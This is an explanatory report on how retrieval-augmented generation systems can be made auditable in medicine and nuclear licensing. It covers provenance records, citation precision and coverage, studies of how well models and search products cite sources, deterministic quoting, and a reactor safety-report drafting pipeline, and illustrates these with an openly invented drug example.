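# Auditable retrieval and generation systems in medicine, infrastructure and other high-stakes fields

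## How retrieval and generation are combined, and what an auditor needs to see

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a way of building question-answering software in which a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and a language model writes the answer from them. Engineers call the collection the corpus, and the structure that makes it searchable the index. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, list clinical question answering, trial screening, triage and diagnosis among its medical uses. Makers of RAG systems for hospitals, power plants and law firms give much the same reason for choosing the design, which is that a reader can trace a statement in the answer to its source document. That is possible only if the system keeps an audit trail, a record that lets an outsider trace a sentence of the answer to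 a passage and see what the system did in between.

### Answering from parameters alone

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. During training, developers run text through the model and repeatedly adjust the parameters to make it better at predicting the next piece of text. When a doctor later types a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, the software picks one, and these steps repeat, without the model looking anything up, until the answer is complete.

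If a language model gives a doctor a dose from its parameters alone, nobody can trace that dose to a particular page, because countless documents shaped those parameters. *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021) explains that a model trained on sequences of words learns assertions, such as that the sky is blue, but doesn't learn to associate those words with the individual documents that contained them. If the doctor asks for a reference, the model generates it the same way it generated the dose, one likely piece after another, so the article it names may not exist.

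A model's knowledge also goes out of date. Kim and colleagues point out that new evidence leads to frequent revisions of guidelines and drug information. The model's parameters do not change unless the model is retrained.

### One dosing question, step by step

Weak kidneys clear many drugs slowly, so a drug taken at an ordinary dose can build up in the blood, and drug labels often list lower doses for patients with kidney disease. In this example, a doctor wants to know the right dose of tavoridine for an adult whose estimated kidney filtration rate is 25 millilitres per minute, well below normal. The drug and all the doses, documents and page numbers below are invented, but the steps are those of an ordinary RAG system.

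Before anyone asks a question, hospital staff choose the documents: the manufacturer's 2025 label, a guideline on kidney disease, the hospital's own protocol and the old 2021 label, which nobody removed. A program then cuts each document into passages, or chunks, which are the units the system stores, retrieves and cites. Engineers choose the passage size. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into separate pieces of 100 words, while Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, used snippets of about 1,000 characters. A careless cut separates information that belongs together, and later steps may not repair the damage. For example, if the label's dosing table is split across two passages, one can contain the row with "15–29" and "250 mg once daily" while the other contains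 the column heading that explains what 15–29 measures.

The program attaches a provenance record to every passage, identifying the document, version and page it came from. For this row, the record might hold the label's title, the edition (March 2025), the section on kidney impairment, page 14 and an identifier for the passage. The program has to attach the record when it cuts the document into passages, because two editions of a label can share whole paragraphs word for word, and the text alone then doesn't show which edition a passage came from.

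The system then searches by keywords, embeddings or both. Keyword search uses an inverted index, which lists the passages that contain each word. BM25, a widely used scoring formula, gives a passage points for every word it shares with the question. Rare words add more points than common ones, repeated words add points with diminishing returns, and the formula corrects for passage length. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) notes that BM25 needs no training. An auditor with the word counts can also recompute a score by hand. Because "tavoridine" is a rare word, BM25 easily finds passages that mention the drug. But it compares words only as strings of characters, so it doesn't match the doctor's "kidney disease" to the label's "renal impairment". Metzler and colleagues call this the vocabulary mismatch problem.

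Embedding search can match passages that share the question's meaning but not its words, such as "kidney disease" and "renal impairment". A trained neural network, the encoder, turns each passage into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The system encodes the question too and looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. In the retriever that Lewis and colleagues used, the score of a passage z for a question x is the inner product d(z) · q(x), which multiplies the two embeddings d(z) and q(x) entry by entry and adds up the results. Many systems use cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by the lengths of the two vectors so that only their direction counts. According to Metzler and colleagues, better recall (finding more of what is relevant) often comes with lower precision than keyword search offers. This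 is a real worry for dosing, because a passage on patients with a filtration rate of 30–59 reads almost exactly like the one on 15–29, and their embeddings may be close together. It is also impossible to tell from the numbers why a passage matched, as one can from shared words in a keyword search.

Many systems therefore run both searches, pool the candidates and use a re-ranking model to score each one against the question again. Only the top few go on to the next step. If the cutoff is five, the 2025 dosing row ranks first, the hospital's protocol on potassium checks second, and three passages from the guideline third to fifth. The 2021 label, with its dose of 500 mg, ranks sixth and is dropped.

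A program then assembles the prompt, the text the language model receives. It contains instructions (answer only from the numbered passages, and give the passage number after each sentence), the five passages and the doctor's question. The model writes that an adult with a filtration rate of 25 should take 250 mg of tavoridine once daily, citing passage 1, and that the ward should check potassium after a week, citing passage 2. The software looks up the two passages' provenance records and turns the numbers into links. The doctor clicks the first link and sees page 14 of the 2025 label.

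This process is less tidy than it looks, because retrieved passages only add to the model's input and the model still uses its parameters to generate text. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a trivia clue about Hemingway, in which their generator began the title of a novel and could then complete it from its parameters, without depending on any particular retrieved document. A model can produce a drug dose in the same way, and the dose can still appear with a citation next to it.

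Citations can also arise in several ways. The model may write passage numbers as it generates the answer, as above. In one system that Worledge and colleagues built, the model copies wording from the sources and a program locates each quotation by matching the text. Other systems write the whole answer first and then search for sources. A source cited post hoc in this way may fit the sentence perfectly even though it played no part in producing it.

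### A proposal to drop the index, and the objection to it

The name RAG comes from Lewis and colleagues, who worked at Facebook AI Research, University College London and New York University. They paired a "parametric memory", the parameters of a text generator, with a "non-parametric memory", an index of Wikipedia. Their version coupled the two more tightly than many later ones. They trained the generator together with the part of the retriever that encodes questions, and in one variant they computed the probability of an answer y to a question x as

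p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the top-ranked passages z. Each passage contributes its own probability for the answer, in proportion to how well it matched the question. The standard pipeline that Kim and colleagues describe simply appends the passages to the prompt. That is easier to build, but no such weight for each passage comes out with the answer. What carried over from 2020 is the case for a memory made of plain text. People can read it and edit it, and replacing an outdated document changes what the system can draw on without any retraining.

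A year later, Metzler and colleagues, all at Google Research, proposed replacing the search index with a single model that would absorb a whole corpus. Training would replace indexing, and running the model would replace retrieval and ranking. The model would have to learn document identifiers along with words and be able to output either. They acknowledged that nobody knew how best to add new documents to such a model, and that a growing corpus would need ever more identifiers. They described the paper as a research proposal, not a roadmap for any Google product. The answers they envisioned included references, so that readers could learn where the information came from. They warned that adding a citation step to a finished language model might produce references that do not fit the text, which is the weakness of post-hoc citation.

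In *Situating Search* (2022), Shah and Bender argued that the idea was fundamentally flawed, in part because nothing in the proposed design guarantees a reliable link between the generated text and the source shown beside it. Their example is a person in the United States who asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse. Which nurse can help depends on the caller's hospital or insurance plan. A list of search results would at least show the names of several providers, whereas a language model might take a number from one page, or make one up, and link to another. A friend of Bender's had a similar experience and waited on hold for a nurse who could not help, according to the University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022). Shah and Bender also objected that a single fluent answer hides the range of sources behind it, so the reader has no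 way to ask what else is in the corpus, or what is missing from it and why. They wanted search systems to put sources in the foreground.

RAG addresses the first half of this better than the second. It keeps an index, so there is at least a real passage to link to. But a doctor who gets two sentences about tavoridine is no better able than the caller in the example to notice the document in sixth place. Researchers have also kept working on moving documents into parameters. *Nonparametric Decoding for Generative Retrieval* (2022) surveys work on models that retrieve a document by generating its title or identifier. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) presents a way to train previously retrieved information into an extra parametric memory, because retrieval requires extra storage and computation. The savings may be worthwhile, but when a system skips a search, an auditor has no retrieved passages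 to inspect.

### Five things an auditor needs

An auditor here means anyone outside the system who checks its answers, such as a hospital pharmacist, a safety inspector or an expert witness. Whether or not the law requires records to be kept, an auditor needs five things. The grouping is original to this report, though most of the items appear in the works above.

1. The source and its version. "Tavoridine label" is too little when two editions are in the corpus with different doses. The auditor needs the edition and the page, and a copy of the document as it stood when the system answered, since a link to a publisher's website may lead to a newer text.

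2. What the system retrieved and what it passed over. This means the ranked list with its scores, including the candidates below the cut. In the example, the list reveals that the corpus contains a second dose, twice as high, and that only its rank kept it out of the prompt. Documents that were never in the corpus will not show up in any ranking, so the auditor also needs an inventory of the corpus.

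3. The link from sentence to passage. Worledge and colleagues set this out formally. They divide an answer into units u₁, u₂ and so on, usually sentences, and give each unit uᵢ a set Qᵢ of quotations from sources; the set is empty for a filler sentence that needs no citation. A link to a whole 60-page label is a citation of sorts, but it leaves the auditor to find the row. Loose references cause similar work. In the evaluation by Kim and colleagues, medical annotators had to compare titles, source names, web addresses and content to establish which retrieved passage, if any, a model's reference meant.

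4. Whether the passage supports the sentence. The technical term is entailment: the passage, if true, makes the sentence true. Worledge and colleagues trained their annotators to use a simple test, which is to ask whether one can truthfully say "According to s, c", with s for the source and c for the claim. They derive two measures from it. Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports at least one claim in the sentence that cites it. Citation coverage is the share of sentences whose claims are all supported by their cited sources. Had the model written "250 mg once daily, with food" and cited a row that does not mention food, the citation would count as precise and the sentence as uncovered. Entailment has limits of its own. The 2021 label entails a dose of 500 mg flawlessly, which is why the version matters, and a passage can entail a sentence without having shaped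 it, a separate property called citation influence.

5. Enough logged detail to repeat the run. That includes the exact model version, the full prompt, the state of the index and the settings, among them the one that controls how much chance enters into the choice of words. It also includes discarded drafts. Worledge and colleagues generated each answer made of quotations ten times and kept the one with the fewest unquoted words. The system in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) can draw dozens of candidate answers and show the one that a scoring model rates highest. A log of the final text alone would conceal the selection. Even a complete log may not bring back the identical answer, especially if the model's provider has since withdrawn that version, but it shows what the system had in front of it.

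Each need depends on the ones before it, so a gap early on makes later checks unreliable. For example, an auditor who cannot tell the editions apart can confirm that a passage supports a sentence and still approve the wrong dose.

### Three quantities called coverage

The word "coverage" has at least three meanings in this literature. Worledge and colleagues use it for citation coverage, as defined above. Kim and colleagues use it for the share of essential facts, which they call must-have statements, that at least one of the top-ranked passages supports; this report calls that evidence coverage. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* uses it for the percentage of questions that the system attempts, or its answer rate. This last meaning is standard in research on systems that can decline to answer, and both *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) and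 *MuninAI* (2026) use it.

The three can differ widely, as an invented test shows. A hospital asks its system 10 questions, and the system answers 8 and declines 2. The 8 answers contain 40 sentences that make factual claims, and the cited passages support every claim in 30 of those sentences. Before the test, pharmacists had listed 50 facts that good answers to all 10 questions would need, and the retrieved passages contain 30 of them.

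| Name used here | What one counts | Result in the example | Called "coverage" by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation coverage | Sentences with every claim supported, out of all sentences with claims | 30 of 40, or 75% | Worledge and colleagues |
| Evidence coverage | Needed facts found in the retrieved passages, out of all needed facts | 30 of 50, or 60% | Kim and colleagues |
| Answer rate | Questions answered, out of all questions asked | 8 of 10, or 80% | *MuninAI* |

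A vendor could truthfully report any of the three percentages under the same word, yet they respond to different changes. If the hospital sets the system to decline three more questions but search as before, the answer rate falls to 50%. Evidence coverage stays at 60% because the passages are the same, and citation coverage may well rise if the dropped answers were the badly supported ones. High citation coverage can also coincide with a dangerous omission. Suppose the search had found the row with the tavoridine dose but missed the protocol on potassium checks. The model could then have written a single sentence about the dose, with a correct citation. Citation coverage would be 100%, but the doctor would not learn from the answer that a blood test was due in a week.

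## An experiment on fluency against ease of checking

Once a system has found the right passages, it can show them unchanged or have a language model rewrite them. Rewriting usually makes the answer shorter and more readable, but the reader then has to compare it with its sources to check whether the meaning has changed. Worledge and colleagues at Stanford University measured what readers gain and lose as an answer moves away from the wording of its sources.

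The study began with a survey of 200 people, spread evenly over four generations, about where they would look for help with a personal medical problem, their taxes, a trivia game and explaining science to a child. Respondents who had used both search engines and chatbots tended to prefer search engines when the stakes were high. They wanted a variety of sources and to know where an answer came from. For lower-stakes tasks they preferred chatbots, which they found convenient and better at giving personalised answers.

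### Five kinds of answer

Worledge and colleagues describe an extractive-abstractive spectrum that runs from a list of search results to a chatbot's free prose. They define five kinds of answer along it by the logical relation between a sentence u and the set Q of quotations it cites. In the table below, Q ⇒ u means that the quotations entail the sentence, so the sentence adds nothing to them. Q ⇔ u means that each entails the other, so the sentence also leaves nothing out. The examples again use the invented drug tavoridine, whose label includes the sentence "Adults with a filtration rate of 15–29 should take 250 mg once daily, in the morning."

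| Kind | Relation | Answer for an adult with a filtration rate of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | u is itself a quotation | The label's sentence alone, with a link |
| Quoted | Q ⇔ u, and u contains each quotation word for word | The label advises that "adults with a filtration rate of 15–29 should take 250 mg once daily, in the morning." |
| Paraphrased | Q ⇔ u | At filtration rates from 15 to 29, the adult dose is 250 mg each morning. |
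| Entailed | Q ⇒ u | An adult with a filtration rate of 25 should take 250 mg once a day. |
| Abstractive | Q ⇒ the cited part of u only | An adult with a filtration rate of 25 should take 250 mg once a day, because damaged kidneys clear the drug slowly. |

The entailed sentence drops the time of day and applies the 15–29 range to a patient whose value is 25, an inference the reader has to repeat to check the sentence. The abstractive sentence adds a reason that may well be true but isn't in the cited label.

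One of the medical questions in the experiment was how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar. The quoted answer consists of nine quotations. In summary, they say that the person may have to test throughout the day and should test as often as their doctor advises. They explain how to prick a finger and use the strip, and say to write down the results and have a laboratory test called A1c at least twice a year. They also say that a sensor under the skin can take readings every five minutes. The entailed answer covers most of this in four sentences, which in summary advise the person to use a finger-prick meter as often as their doctor recommends, keep a record, have an A1c test at least twice a year, or consider a continuous monitor.

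The second answer is much easier to read, but it omits the remark about testing throughout the day, which was the closest thing in the quotations to advice on how often to test at home with a meter. An answer with this omission can still meet the definition of an entailed answer, because every remaining statement can still follow from its source.

### How the comparison worked

Worledge and colleagues used 480 queries from four sets: real Google searches, similar searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and consumers' medical questions. For the first two sets, a program selected passages from the top 50 Google results. The other two sets came with passages chosen in advance to contain the answer. The passages for the medical questions were from WebMD, a consumer health website.

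The researchers compared seven systems, five of which were their own, one for each kind of answer. GPT-4 wrote the quoted answer from the passages, then rewrote it into the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions without seeing the passages again. The extractive version showed the passages from which the quotations came. All five therefore used the same evidence for each query, so a better search could not explain why raters preferred one to another.

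In the sixth system, GPT-4 answered from its parameters, and a Google service called Vertex then looked for passages to support each sentence. The seventh was the public version of Google's Gemini chatbot from August and September 2024, which had a feature that finds sources for a finished answer. Google says these are not necessarily the sources Gemini used to write the answer, so at least some of its citations are post hoc.

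The raters were 31 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had passed a screening test. They scored fluency and perceived utility on three-point scales and judged citation precision and citation coverage. The fifth measure, time to verify, was the time from when a worker opened a sentence with its sources to when the worker decided whether the sources supported all of it. Because people read at different speeds, the researchers divided each time by the same worker's average for quoted answers. They also prevented workers from checking citations for the same query in two versions, because a worker would already have known the sources the second time.

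### What changed as the wording moved away from the source

Fluency and perceived utility rose as answers became more abstractive. Between the extractive answers and GPT-4 with post-hoc citations, perceived utility rose by as much as 200%, while the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%. The 200% figure presumably comes from rescaled scores, because raters gave between 1 and 3 points, and a 200% rise on that scale would require the average to go from the lowest possible score to the highest. The order of the systems is more informative than the size of the gain.

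The paper's failure analysis gives more detail on the citations. The third column below shows percentages calculated from its counts.

| System | Average words per answer | Sentences without full support | Share of those with no citation at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 134 of 1,381 (10%) | 68% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 145 of 1,288 (11%) | 29% |
| Entailed | 33 | 115 of 776 (15%) | 20% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 216 of 907 (24%) | 42% |
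| GPT-4, post-hoc citations | 34 | 520 of 920 (57%) | 68% |
| Gemini | 48 | 1,157 of 1,391 (83%) | 84% |

Rewording and condensing reduced support fairly little, with the failure rate rising from 10% for quoted answers to 15% for entailed ones. The largest increase among the researchers' own systems, from 24% to 57%, was between the two that were free to add uncited claims. The same model wrote both systems' answers, which were about equally long, but one system began from quotations and the other looked for sources after the answer was finished. Much of the headline fall in citation coverage therefore seems to come from when the system found its evidence, and less from abstraction itself. In the main results, citation coverage was 43.4% for GPT-4 with post-hoc citations and 15.0% for Gemini.

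Citation precision supports the same conclusion. It stayed between 95% and 100% in all the versions that began from quotations, and was significantly lower in the other two. Worledge and colleagues examined a sample of the bad citations from those two and found that most were to passages that shared keywords with the sentence but didn't support it. For example, a sentence about the purpose of plain English cited a page about punctuation in a standards organisation's documents.

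The last column of the table shows that 67% of the unsupported sentences in entailed answers had a citation that supported part of the sentence. A reader can spot a missing citation at a glance, but has to read the source closely to discover that it supports only part of a sentence.

Sentences also took longer to verify. Turning a quoted answer into a paraphrase, which adds and removes no information, increased the time per sentence by over 40%. Sentences from GPT-4 with post-hoc citations took up to three times as long as quoted ones. One reason may be that they had an average of 3.14 citations each, compared with 1.19 for quoted sentences. But Gemini never gave more than one citation per sentence, and its sentences still took longer to check than those in any version that began from quotations. Times also rose among fully supported sentences alone, so the extra time people spend on errors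 does not fully explain the increase.

Entailed answers had little more than half as many words as quoted ones. Even so, among answers with a citation in every sentence, checking a whole entailed answer took at least as long as checking a whole quoted one.

### Limits of the experiment

The raters judged whether an answer seemed useful, and nobody systematically checked whether it was correct. The top score was for answers that were concise and seemed satisfying, so the scale favoured brevity. More freedom in wording also allows mistakes in reasoning. When Gemini was asked which of two films had the director who was born earlier, it chose the film whose director was born in 1956, even though it gave the other director's year of birth as 1937 in the same sentence.

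Medical questions departed from the overall pattern because perceived utility did not improve between quotation and paraphrase, and rose only with the entailed answers. Paraphrasing still made the answers slower to check. Length seems to be the reason utility did not improve, since paraphrasing reworded the same content. Of 129 quoted medical answers sampled, 25 fell short of the top utility score, and 80% of those were too long. A designer who wants shorter medical answers might therefore try selecting fewer quotations before letting a model rewrite them, though the experiment did not test that.

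The raters were lay people, and a pharmacist who knows the subject might check faster or notice more. Worledge and colleagues rechecked 16 citations in quoted answers that raters had marked as imprecise and disagreed with 13 of those judgments, so the real precision was probably a little higher than reported. The medical passages came from a dataset chosen to contain the answers, whereas a hospital's system has to find them. In the two sets that relied on a live search, the versions built on quotations declined 44 of 300 sampled queries, while GPT-4 with post-hoc citations declined 4. The researchers acknowledge that the quotation-based versions were also too slow and expensive for a commercial product.

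### Products from 2023 and models from 2025 and 2026

An earlier audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), had suggested a trade-off between fluency and ease of checking. In February and March 2023, the researchers put 1,450 queries to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, and had 34 workers judge the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The share of fully supported sentences ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for perplexity.ai.

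Liu and colleagues also found that products with more precise citations seemed less useful, with a correlation of −0.96. The four products' averages alone reproduce that figure, so it appears to rest on four data points. Average utility varied only from 4.34 to 4.62 on a five-point scale. The researchers suspected that copying was the cause. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, which made its citations precise, but it sometimes copied text that had little to do with the question.

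The Stanford experiment was a better test of this idea because it held the evidence constant and changed only the wording. Precision barely fell as answers became more useful, which suggests that the trade-off in the 2023 products was not inevitable. The comparison is loose because Liu and colleagues defined precision more strictly, requiring support for the whole sentence, either from the citation alone or from all the sentence's citations together.

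Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a recent test in medicine in *Verifiable by Construction*. They instructed 14 models to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. The models answered 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and all received the same guideline sections. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in its source. A language model then judged whether the quotations supported every point in the sentence they were attached to.

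Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but those quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. Full support was more common for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at 75.6%, and highest for the smaller GPT-5 mini, at 78.3%. In nearly all of Opus 5's failures, the quotations supported only part of the claim. For example, a model might quote "250 mg once daily" for the sentence about tavoridine but leave out the column heading that limits this dose to filtration rates of 15–29. The quotation is real and relevant, but the doctor can't confirm from it that the dose is right for this patient.

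When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the fully supported share of Opus 5's claims rose to 85.1%. The sections usually contained the evidence, but the model had quoted too little of it. Their standard is also stricter than the one in the Stanford experiment, because the judge saw only the question, the sentence and the quotations, while the Stanford raters could read the text around each quotation. The 37.1% measures whether a clinician could verify a claim without opening the guideline, so it doesn't show that models have become worse since 2024. Another language model wrote the questions from sections of the guidelines, so real questions from doctors may be harder to match to a passage.

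Outside medicine, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested research agents, programs that search the web repeatedly and write a long report with references. They ran 14 models on 130 queries. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked, but a language model acting as judge found that the cited page supported the facts in only 39–77% of cases. As the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the failures may be an artefact of the method, because the software assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the citation was not meant to cover.

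GPT-5 mini had the best result in the clinical test and the lowest of any leading commercial model in the test of research agents. A hospital therefore can't infer how well a product will cite sources from the model it uses. It needs test results for the whole system on the kind of question the hospital will ask.

The error rate also depends on the unit being counted. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how AI search engines choose and cite sources, reports a seemingly much better result from Xu and colleagues, who classed only about 11% of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported. But they had first broken the text into its smallest separate claims. If a sentence makes five such claims and each has an 89% chance of support, independently of the others, the chance that all five are supported is 0.89⁵, or about 56%. A low error rate per claim can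 therefore still leave a large share of sentences with at least one unsupported claim.

Some evidence favours post-hoc citation, in which a system adds citations in a second pass. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared it with citing while writing, mostly using one small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. On a set of open-ended questions, the more advanced post-hoc method included 75% of the known correct citations, while its citing-while-writing counterpart included 37%. They call this share "coverage", which is another meaning of the word. On a fact-checking set, citing while writing was more accurate but much less complete. They recommend post-hoc citation as the default for high-stakes uses.

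This doesn't quite contradict the Stanford result. The method that did well there chose its quotations before writing rather than adding citations as it wrote, and the post-hoc system that did badly had written its answer without sources. A second pass can evidently find good citations if retrieval is strong.

### Letting software copy the quotations

Worledge and colleagues recommend extractive or quoted answers for high-stakes work where the information is already in a usable form, such as when a clinician reads a patient's history. When a system has to rewrite the information, for example to explain a medical record to the patient, they found no kind of answer that was both highly useful and easy to verify. One of their suggestions is to quote the important parts and write the rest more freely. Yeung and two colleagues at Invetech, a medical device design company, had described a way to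 build such a mixture in *Deterministic Quoting* in 2024.

Deterministic quoting takes the wording of every quotation from a database instead of from the language model. The database holds passages about a paragraph long, each with a unique reference string. The model receives passages with their strings and writes an answer, marking each quotation with the string of its passage. The program discards the model's version of the quotation, looks up the string and inserts the stored passage. If no passage has that string, the model made it up, and the program treats the quotation as invalid. The screen shows inserted passages on a blue background and the model's own sentences on a white one.

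When a database lookup supplies the quotation, the model doesn't write the dose and so can't change a digit in it. How much this adds depends on the model. When Zhang and colleagues asked for exact quotations without a lookup, all of Claude Opus 5's passed the check, with small allowances for formatting and ellipses, but only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's did. With the lookup, the wording is reliable for either model. Commercial suppliers now offer related functions. Onweller and colleagues mention one from Anthropic that returns the exact character positions of the cited text in the source document.

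Yeung reports a preliminary comparison with an ordinary RAG system. Invented statements outside the quotations fell from 12% to 2%, and the share of queries answered rose from 83% to 88%. But the comparison used only 60 cases, from a dataset that is not public, and the rise in queries answered amounts to about three of them. One can conclude at most that the method did no obvious harm to the answers. It makes them longer, because the basic version always displays whole passages.

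The model still chooses which passage the lookup copies. If it chose tavoridine's 2021 label instead of the 2025 one, the lookup would accurately copy the outdated dose of 500 mg. Yeung lists multiple revisions of a document as one of the difficulties in creating unique reference strings. If both editions of a label had the same string, the program could insert a passage from the edition that the model had not chosen. The white text also needs checking because, as Willison (2024) pointed out, the model may still put invented details around a genuine quotation.

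An exact quotation can also mislead when it is taken out of context. In the Stanford experiment, an answer about India's constitution quoted, word for word, a statement that the right to property is a legal right but not a fundamental one. The source was an exam question that asked students whether the statement was correct. A reader who sees only the quotation cannot know this, so readers still need a link to the full page and the time to open it.

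## Drafting a reactor's safety report from its own documents

Quoting sources word for word works for a short answer, but the operator of a nuclear reactor has to write a safety report with dozens of sections from documents that may go back decades. *From Data to Evidence*, by Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, describes a RAG system that drafts such a report. The three work at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and tried the system on a reactor at Idaho State University. Their rule is that the evidence chain, the path from each statement back to a document, is authoritative, not the language model. The model may combine and phrase what the documents contain but may not add facts from its training.

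The reactor, an AGN-201M, has had a licence from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) since 1967. Its power is only 5 watts, according to the NRC's *Idaho State University* page, whereas a large power station produces several billion watts of heat. This low power makes it a fairly safe place to try automatic drafting, though the university still has to produce a full safety report.

### Why licensing needs traceability, consistency and completeness

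An applicant for a research reactor licence submits a final safety analysis report, which describes the reactor and its site, analyses possible accidents and covers operating procedures and emergency planning. The NRC's guide to these reports, NUREG-1537, specifies the topics for each section. Mandelli and colleagues conclude that a drafting tool must meet three requirements.

Traceability means an NRC reviewer can follow every factual claim to a specific place in a document. Consistency means a parameter such as the rated thermal power, the maximum heat output the reactor may produce, has the same value throughout. If the chapter on accidents assumes a lower power than the chapter on the core, the accident analysis may not apply to the reactor in the application. The NRC then sends a request for additional information, which delays the review while the applicant answers. Completeness means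 every section covers all its required topics. Omissions also delay the review.

An ordinary language model can fail on all of these without any visible sign. Its draft may contain a plausible value found in none of the applicant's documents, different values for the same quantity in two chapters, or fluent text that obscures a lack of information on a topic.

Questions from the regulator take up much of a licensing review. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, reports an analysis of more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications. Most of the contact between the NRC and applicants was to exchange information, through requests and audits for example, and 95% of the interactions involved no issue that blocked the application. His example of the current burden is NuScale, a developer of small power reactors, at $500 million and seven years in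 about 2020. University reactors cost far less to license but can also wait a long time. The NRC renewed Idaho State's licence nearly eleven years after the application of November 1995 (Hughes, 2006, *Issuance of Amendment No. 6 to Facility Operating License No. R-110*). Better drafting would shorten only part of such a wait.

### Preparing the documents

The corpus for the Idaho State reactor has about 140 documents, including scanned design papers, licence amendments, equipment spreadsheets and internal notes. A program splits them into passages at section headings instead of at a fixed length, so that a paragraph on coolant flow stays in one piece. It stores each table's rows together with the column headings, caption and page number.

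For each figure, the program stores the caption and, if an image-reading model is available, a written description of the picture. This makes figures searchable. But it also means a model wrote part of the evidence, so an auditor who follows a citation to such a description still has to look at the figure.

Each passage receives a provenance record, which Mandelli and colleagues call an evidence contract. It holds the document's name and file path, the page, the section title, the time the system read the document, and a content hash, which is a short string calculated from the content. Changing even one digit of the content changes the hash, so an auditor can tell whether the stored text is still the text that the system read. The record stays with the passage through every later stage.

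Software then labels the technical terms in each passage. It uses fixed patterns to find regulations, plant systems, accident types and values with units, and converts different spellings of the same regulation to one identifier. A statistical language tool labels components and the ways they fail. A search for loss-of-coolant accidents, for instance, can then be limited to passages that mention them.

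A registry tracks document versions by giving each document a fixed identity, such as "technical specifications", plus an amendment number and an effective date. It marks the latest version as active, older versions as superseded, and general guidance, such as an NRC regulatory guide, as reference. Searches prioritize active documents and use superseded ones only if the active ones do not provide enough evidence.

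A hospital with such a registry could mark the 2021 label for tavoridine as superseded, so that the search would favor the new dose over the old one. The old dose could still appear in the draft if the search found too little in the 2025 label. Mandelli and colleagues allow this because an old document may be the only one that covers a topic, but they do not describe any warning in the draft, so the reader would have to notice the date of the cited source.

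### Three stores and one ranking

The system keeps the prepared material in three places. A full-text store returns the complete wording of a passage and its provenance record. A vector database holds the embeddings, with a BM25 keyword index of the same passages alongside it. A knowledge graph, a network of labelled items and the links between them, records which section and document a passage belongs to, which sections come before and after it, and which regulations, components and parameters it mentions. The graph contains no full text.

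When a search finds a passage, the system also retrieves what the graph connects to it. This can reveal relations that an embedding score does not identify, such as two passages from different documents citing the same safety requirement, or a value in chapter 4 also appearing in chapter 7.

The embedding search and the keyword search each produce a ranked list, but their scores are on different scales. The system therefore ignores the scores and combines the ranks by a method called reciprocal rank fusion. The combined score of a passage c is

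s(c) = Σ wᵥ / (60 + rᵥ(c) + 1),

where the sum runs over the two searches, rᵥ(c) is the passage's rank in search v, and wᵥ is the weight of that search. Embedding search has a weight of 1.0 and keyword search a weight of 1.5. The added 1 suggests that ranks start from zero, so the top passage has rank 0 and the fifth has rank 4. Two invented passages show how the weights work.

| Passage | Place by meaning | Place by keyword | Calculation | Score |
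|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | Fifth | 1.0/61 + 1.5/65 | 0.0395 |
| B | Fifth | First | 1.0/65 + 1.5/61 | 0.0400 |

The two passages would tie if the weights were equal, but Passage B ranks higher because the system gives more weight to exact wording. This weighting is reasonable in a corpus full of names such as "10 CFR 50.46", a federal rule on emergency cooling, because a slightly different number refers to a different rule.

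The margin is small because the constant 60 reduces the score differences between ranks. A passage that falls from first to fifth place by keyword loses only 0.0015. Appearing in both lists matters far more. If the lists are long enough and a passage gets no score from a list it doesn't appear in, a passage ranked 41st in both lists scores 0.0248, slightly more than the 0.0246 for a passage ranked first by keyword but missing from the embedding results.

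### Checks before and after the model writes

Rank fusion puts some passage at the top even if the corpus contains nothing useful on the topic. Before the model writes a section, the software therefore automatically estimates evidence coverage by comparing the retrieved passages with each topic that NUREG-1537 requires there. To count as covering a topic, a passage needs a similarity score of at least 0.40 for a system description, 0.35 for a parameter value, 0.30 for a design basis (the conditions that the design must meet) and 0.20 for an analysis result. A score up to 0.10 below the threshold counts as a near miss. If no passage reaches the threshold, the software warns an analyst, who can add documents or change the search before the model runs.

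The estimate is rough because a passage can resemble a topic without containing the fact. For example, "Appendix B gives the rated thermal power" is very close in meaning to the topic "rated thermal power", but it contains no number.

Each section also has a template, or directive, with the required topics, the output format and a hint that steers the search towards documents about this reactor. The template also lists any systems the reactor does not have. For example, NRC guidance discusses emergency core cooling at length, but the AGN-201M has no such system, and a model that reads the guidance may describe one anyway. If the template marks a system as not applicable, the software inserts a short statement that it does not apply, without calling the model.

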